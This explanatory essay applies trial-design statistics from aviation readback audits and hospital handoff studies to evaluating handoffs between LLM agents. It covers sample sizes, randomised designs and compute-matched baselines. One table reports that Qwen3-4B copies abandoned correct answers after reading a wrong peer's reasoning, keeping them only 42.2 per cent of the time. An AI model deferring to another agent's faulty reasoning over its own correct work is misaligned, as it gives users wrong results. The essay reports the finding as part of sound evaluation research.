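ICAO audits how well its member countries supervise aviation safety. Its *USOAP Update* (2025) contains the current audit questions for air traffic services, which are part of a set of 851. For question 7.119, auditors check whether a country ensures that people comply with standard phraseology and the readback rules. They look for a mechanism that ensures compliance and for documents that set out the requirements, then mark the answer "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory". This is a priority question,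 meaning that a "not satisfactory" answer may indicate that the country can't find or fix operational safety problems.

ICAO's audit programme assesses a country's capacity for oversight, and a separate checklist covers how far the country has implemented each standard, according to an expert group whose recommendations appear in *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2024). A country could therefore pass the audit without knowing how often its pilots read clearances back.

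Pakistan went further by having people listen to the radio traffic, a method it presented to a regional meeting in August 2025 in ICAO's *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025). The air traffic control provider fills in a checklist at random times, and government inspectors listen to randomly chosen recordings from towers, approach units and area control centres.

The checklist has a row for each kind of instruction, such as a level, a heading or permission to cross a runway, and a separate part for drivers. For each instruction, the listener notes whether the controller gave the correct clearance, whether the pilot read it back, whether the readback revealed a discrepancy and what the controller did about it. Checking the clearance itself is a good idea because it covers the controller's own mistakes. But the checklist has no column for what the aircraft did next, and the paper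 reports no results.

Listening to a random sample of radio traffic is an efficient way to measure how often pilots use the readback protocol. At the rate in Cardosi's en route recordings, ten hours would contain about 760 clearances, enough to estimate the share of full readbacks to within about three percentage points. But those ten hours would contain only about six readback errors, and there is a roughly even chance that the controller would catch all of them. An inspector could therefore easily hear no uncaught errors at a unit where they happen every week.

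With agents, a harness can check all messages, so nobody needs to sample them. But if it rejects every form with an empty field, the compliance rate will always be 100 per cent, whether or not the entries are true.

### How many clearances a trial would need

Suppose an aviation authority wants to test a new readback rule that it hopes will halve the number of errors that controllers miss. In Cardosi's recordings there were 3 in 3,576 clearances, so the rate without the new rule is *p*₁ = 0.00084 and the hoped-for rate is *p*₂ = 0.00042. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power). The number of clearances needed in each group is then approximately

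*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The result is about 56,000 clearances in each group, or roughly 740 hours of recordings. Cardosi's analysts listened to 47 hours.

Those 56,000 clearances would contain about 47 uncaught errors under the old rule and 24 under the new one. For any rare event, detecting a halving takes about 47 expected events in the group without the new practice. This helps explain why almost nobody runs trials with accidents as the outcome. A rough estimate is that one instruction in 41 million leads to a runway incursion because of a readback error, so a trial counting those incursions would need about 1.9 billion instructions in each group. Counting errors instead makes a trial possible, but the trial rests on the assumption that fewer errors mean fewer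 accidents.

Even the figure of 56,000 is uncertain, because it is based on three observed errors. Given the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate, the real requirement could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 270,000.

The formula also assumes that clearances are independent, but controllers at the same centre share habits, training and traffic. If the authority assigned whole centres to the old or new rule and sampled 7,000 clearances from each, the formula would give eight centres per group. A correlation of 0.001 between clearances from the same centre would raise that to 64 per group, which is more centres than the United States has.

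Agents are easier to study because they make errors more often and their jobs are easier to repeat. If 2 per cent of refund jobs go wrong, detecting a drop to 1 per cent takes about 2,300 jobs in each group, which a harness can run on test data without affecting customers.

### Before-and-after studies and random assignment

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found 13 original studies of handoff formats that measured patients' outcomes. Only four randomly assigned the format, and the rest compared the same wards before and after they adopted it.

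A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the format from that of anything else that changed, such as new staff or a milder flu season. Hospitals also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. In the study of team training in American veterans' hospitals, deaths after surgery also fell in the hospitals still waiting for training. Comparing only the trained hospitals before and after would have counted their whole improvement as an effect of training.

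Random assignment deals with this problem because a mild winter helps both groups. Researchers usually assign whole wards instead of individual patients, since a doctor who has learned I-PASS can't unlearn it when treating patients in the control group.

Many hospitals don't want to withhold a promising format from half their wards. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the format, but they start at different times in a random order. If there are six wards and one switches every two months from the start of month three, two wards are using the format in month five and four are not. Researchers can compare the six wards in that month and also compare each ward with its own past. Both randomised trials of I-PASS used this design.

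One weakness of the design is that more wards use the format late in the trial than early, so researchers have to separate the format's effect from other changes over time. Another is that staff who move between wards may take the format with them before it officially starts there.

Randomizing the order of a rollout doesn't separate the effect of a form from the effect of the training introduced with it. At Dongola Specialized Hospital in Sudan, managers introduced checklists together with workshops and role play. According to *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, staff stated how ill the patient was in 21.6 per cent of 37 handoffs at first, and in over two-thirds of 74 handoffs in the next round. These results don't show whether the checklist would have been enough by itself. Testing that takes four groups of wards: one with only the checklist,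 one with only the training, one with both and one with neither.

For agents, the closest equivalent to training without a form is an extra instruction in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tested handoffs with confidential details, they included an arm in which agents wrote free text but were explicitly told to keep the limits on who could know what. If such an instruction works as well as a template, the designer doesn't need the template.

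### What tests with agents can hold constant

Researchers can repeat an agent handoff with one detail removed, whereas a hospital can't hand over a patient twice, once with an allergy mentioned and once without. Sun and colleagues replayed the same 64 handoffs with one field left out. Researchers can also send one message to several receivers. Yang and colleagues used a fixed template with no sending model, so any difference in how the five models read a question had to come from the receiver.

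Two checkers can also examine the same decisions, which ensures that neither gets a harder set and requires no extra decisions. Chen and colleagues did this with 61 decisions, and code caught 48 violations while the model checker caught 36. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 is possible only if code caught all 36 violations that the model checker caught and 12 more. If the same counts had come from two separate sets of 61 decisions, the p-value would have been about 0.02, because one set might have been harder.

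It can't make up for a lack of errors, though. With gpt-oss-20b, only four decisions could be compared, and the two checkers did equally well on them.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared revisions that started from the same answers. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered exam questions independently. Each copy then revised its own saved answers, either after a message from another copy or without one. The table gives results for medical questions. The overall accuracy figures are partly estimates, because the researchers didn't rerun every question that all three copies had got right.

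| What the receiver got | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers corrected when the sender was right | Right answers kept when the sender was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 70.3% | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Sender's full reasoning | 70.9% | 80.2% | 42.2% |

The messages barely changed accuracy because they had two large effects, one helpful and one harmful, that nearly cancelled out. A designer who knew this would try to keep the first and prevent the second.

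### A fair trial of a readback

A readback adds model calls, and extra calls can improve results even if no agent communicates. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat a single agent that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and combine the results. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time and a debate between five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time. A vote among the five agents' first answers, before the debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

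Sajjadi Mohammadabadi infers from this that a study can show communication helps only if the comparison group used at least as many resources as the communicating group, and can show it doesn't help only if the comparison group used no more.

The manifest study does not meet this standard. Plain JSON handoffs averaged 4.20 model calls per job, compared with 4.75 for signed manifests and 6.36 for JSON with a model checker. With signed manifests or a model checker, the merger also got a second attempt after a failed check, which it never got with plain JSON, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt.

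For the refund job, every arm could get two extra calls before any money moves:

| Arm | First extra call | Second extra call |
|---|---|---|
| Rethinking | The subagent reviews the job privately | It reviews the job again |
| Unchecked readback | The subagent lists what it is about to do | It reviews its own list |
| Checked readback | The subagent lists what it is about to do | The orchestrator compares the list with the manager's messages |

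The difference in results between the first two arms measures how much writing a readback helps, and the difference between the last two measures how much it helps to have the sender check it.

Systems that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computing, so the trial should record tokens and cost too. The token limit can also change which system looks better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) limited the thinking tokens of Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a limit of 100, a team of agents working in sequence got 46.2 per cent of questions right and a single agent got 33.3 per cent. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent was ahead, by 55.1 to 50.7 per cent. It was hard to establish how many tokens were actually used, and by one count the single agent used only about 1,270 when it was allowed 10,000.

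The trial also has to count completed work as well as errors avoided. Suppose that 1,000 jobs without a check end with 950 correct and 50 wrong, while a strict check leaves 800 correct, 10 wrong and 190 stopped for a person to sort out. If a wrong job costs €100 and a stopped one €20, the total is €5,000 without the check and €4,800 with it, so the check saves only €200. If a stopped job costs €25, the total with the check rises to €5,750, which is €750 more than without it.

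Two models, A and B, can be paired as orchestrator and subagent in four ways, and the trial should include all of them. A readback that works when A instructs B may fail when A instructs another copy of A, because the copy may share A's misreadings.

The best test tasks are the shop's past refund batches for which the finance team already knows the right result. Most should be ordinary jobs, in about their usual proportion, because a test set full of planted errors makes false alarms look rarer than they will be in practice. The subagent should also lack something the orchestrator knows, such as the manager's remark about wholesale customers, because a message can't add information if both already have the same information.

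Someone then needs to read a sample of the messages and sort the jobs by whether the message was intact and whether the result was right. If the result was wrong even though the message was intact, the problem is probably in the subagent's work, which a better handoff won't fix. Jobs that succeeded despite a damaged message did so through luck or another safeguard, and the next such job may fail.

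The team should fix its measures and sample size before the trial, because it is easy to find a flattering measure after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues did this before their first model call and listed every later change, including those they made after seeing some results. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a second researcher rebuilt an experiment from a written protocol without access to the original system or its results. The researcher first wrote new prompts to the same specification and only later used the original ones. If a readback helps only with its original wording, it would need a new trial in every new harness.
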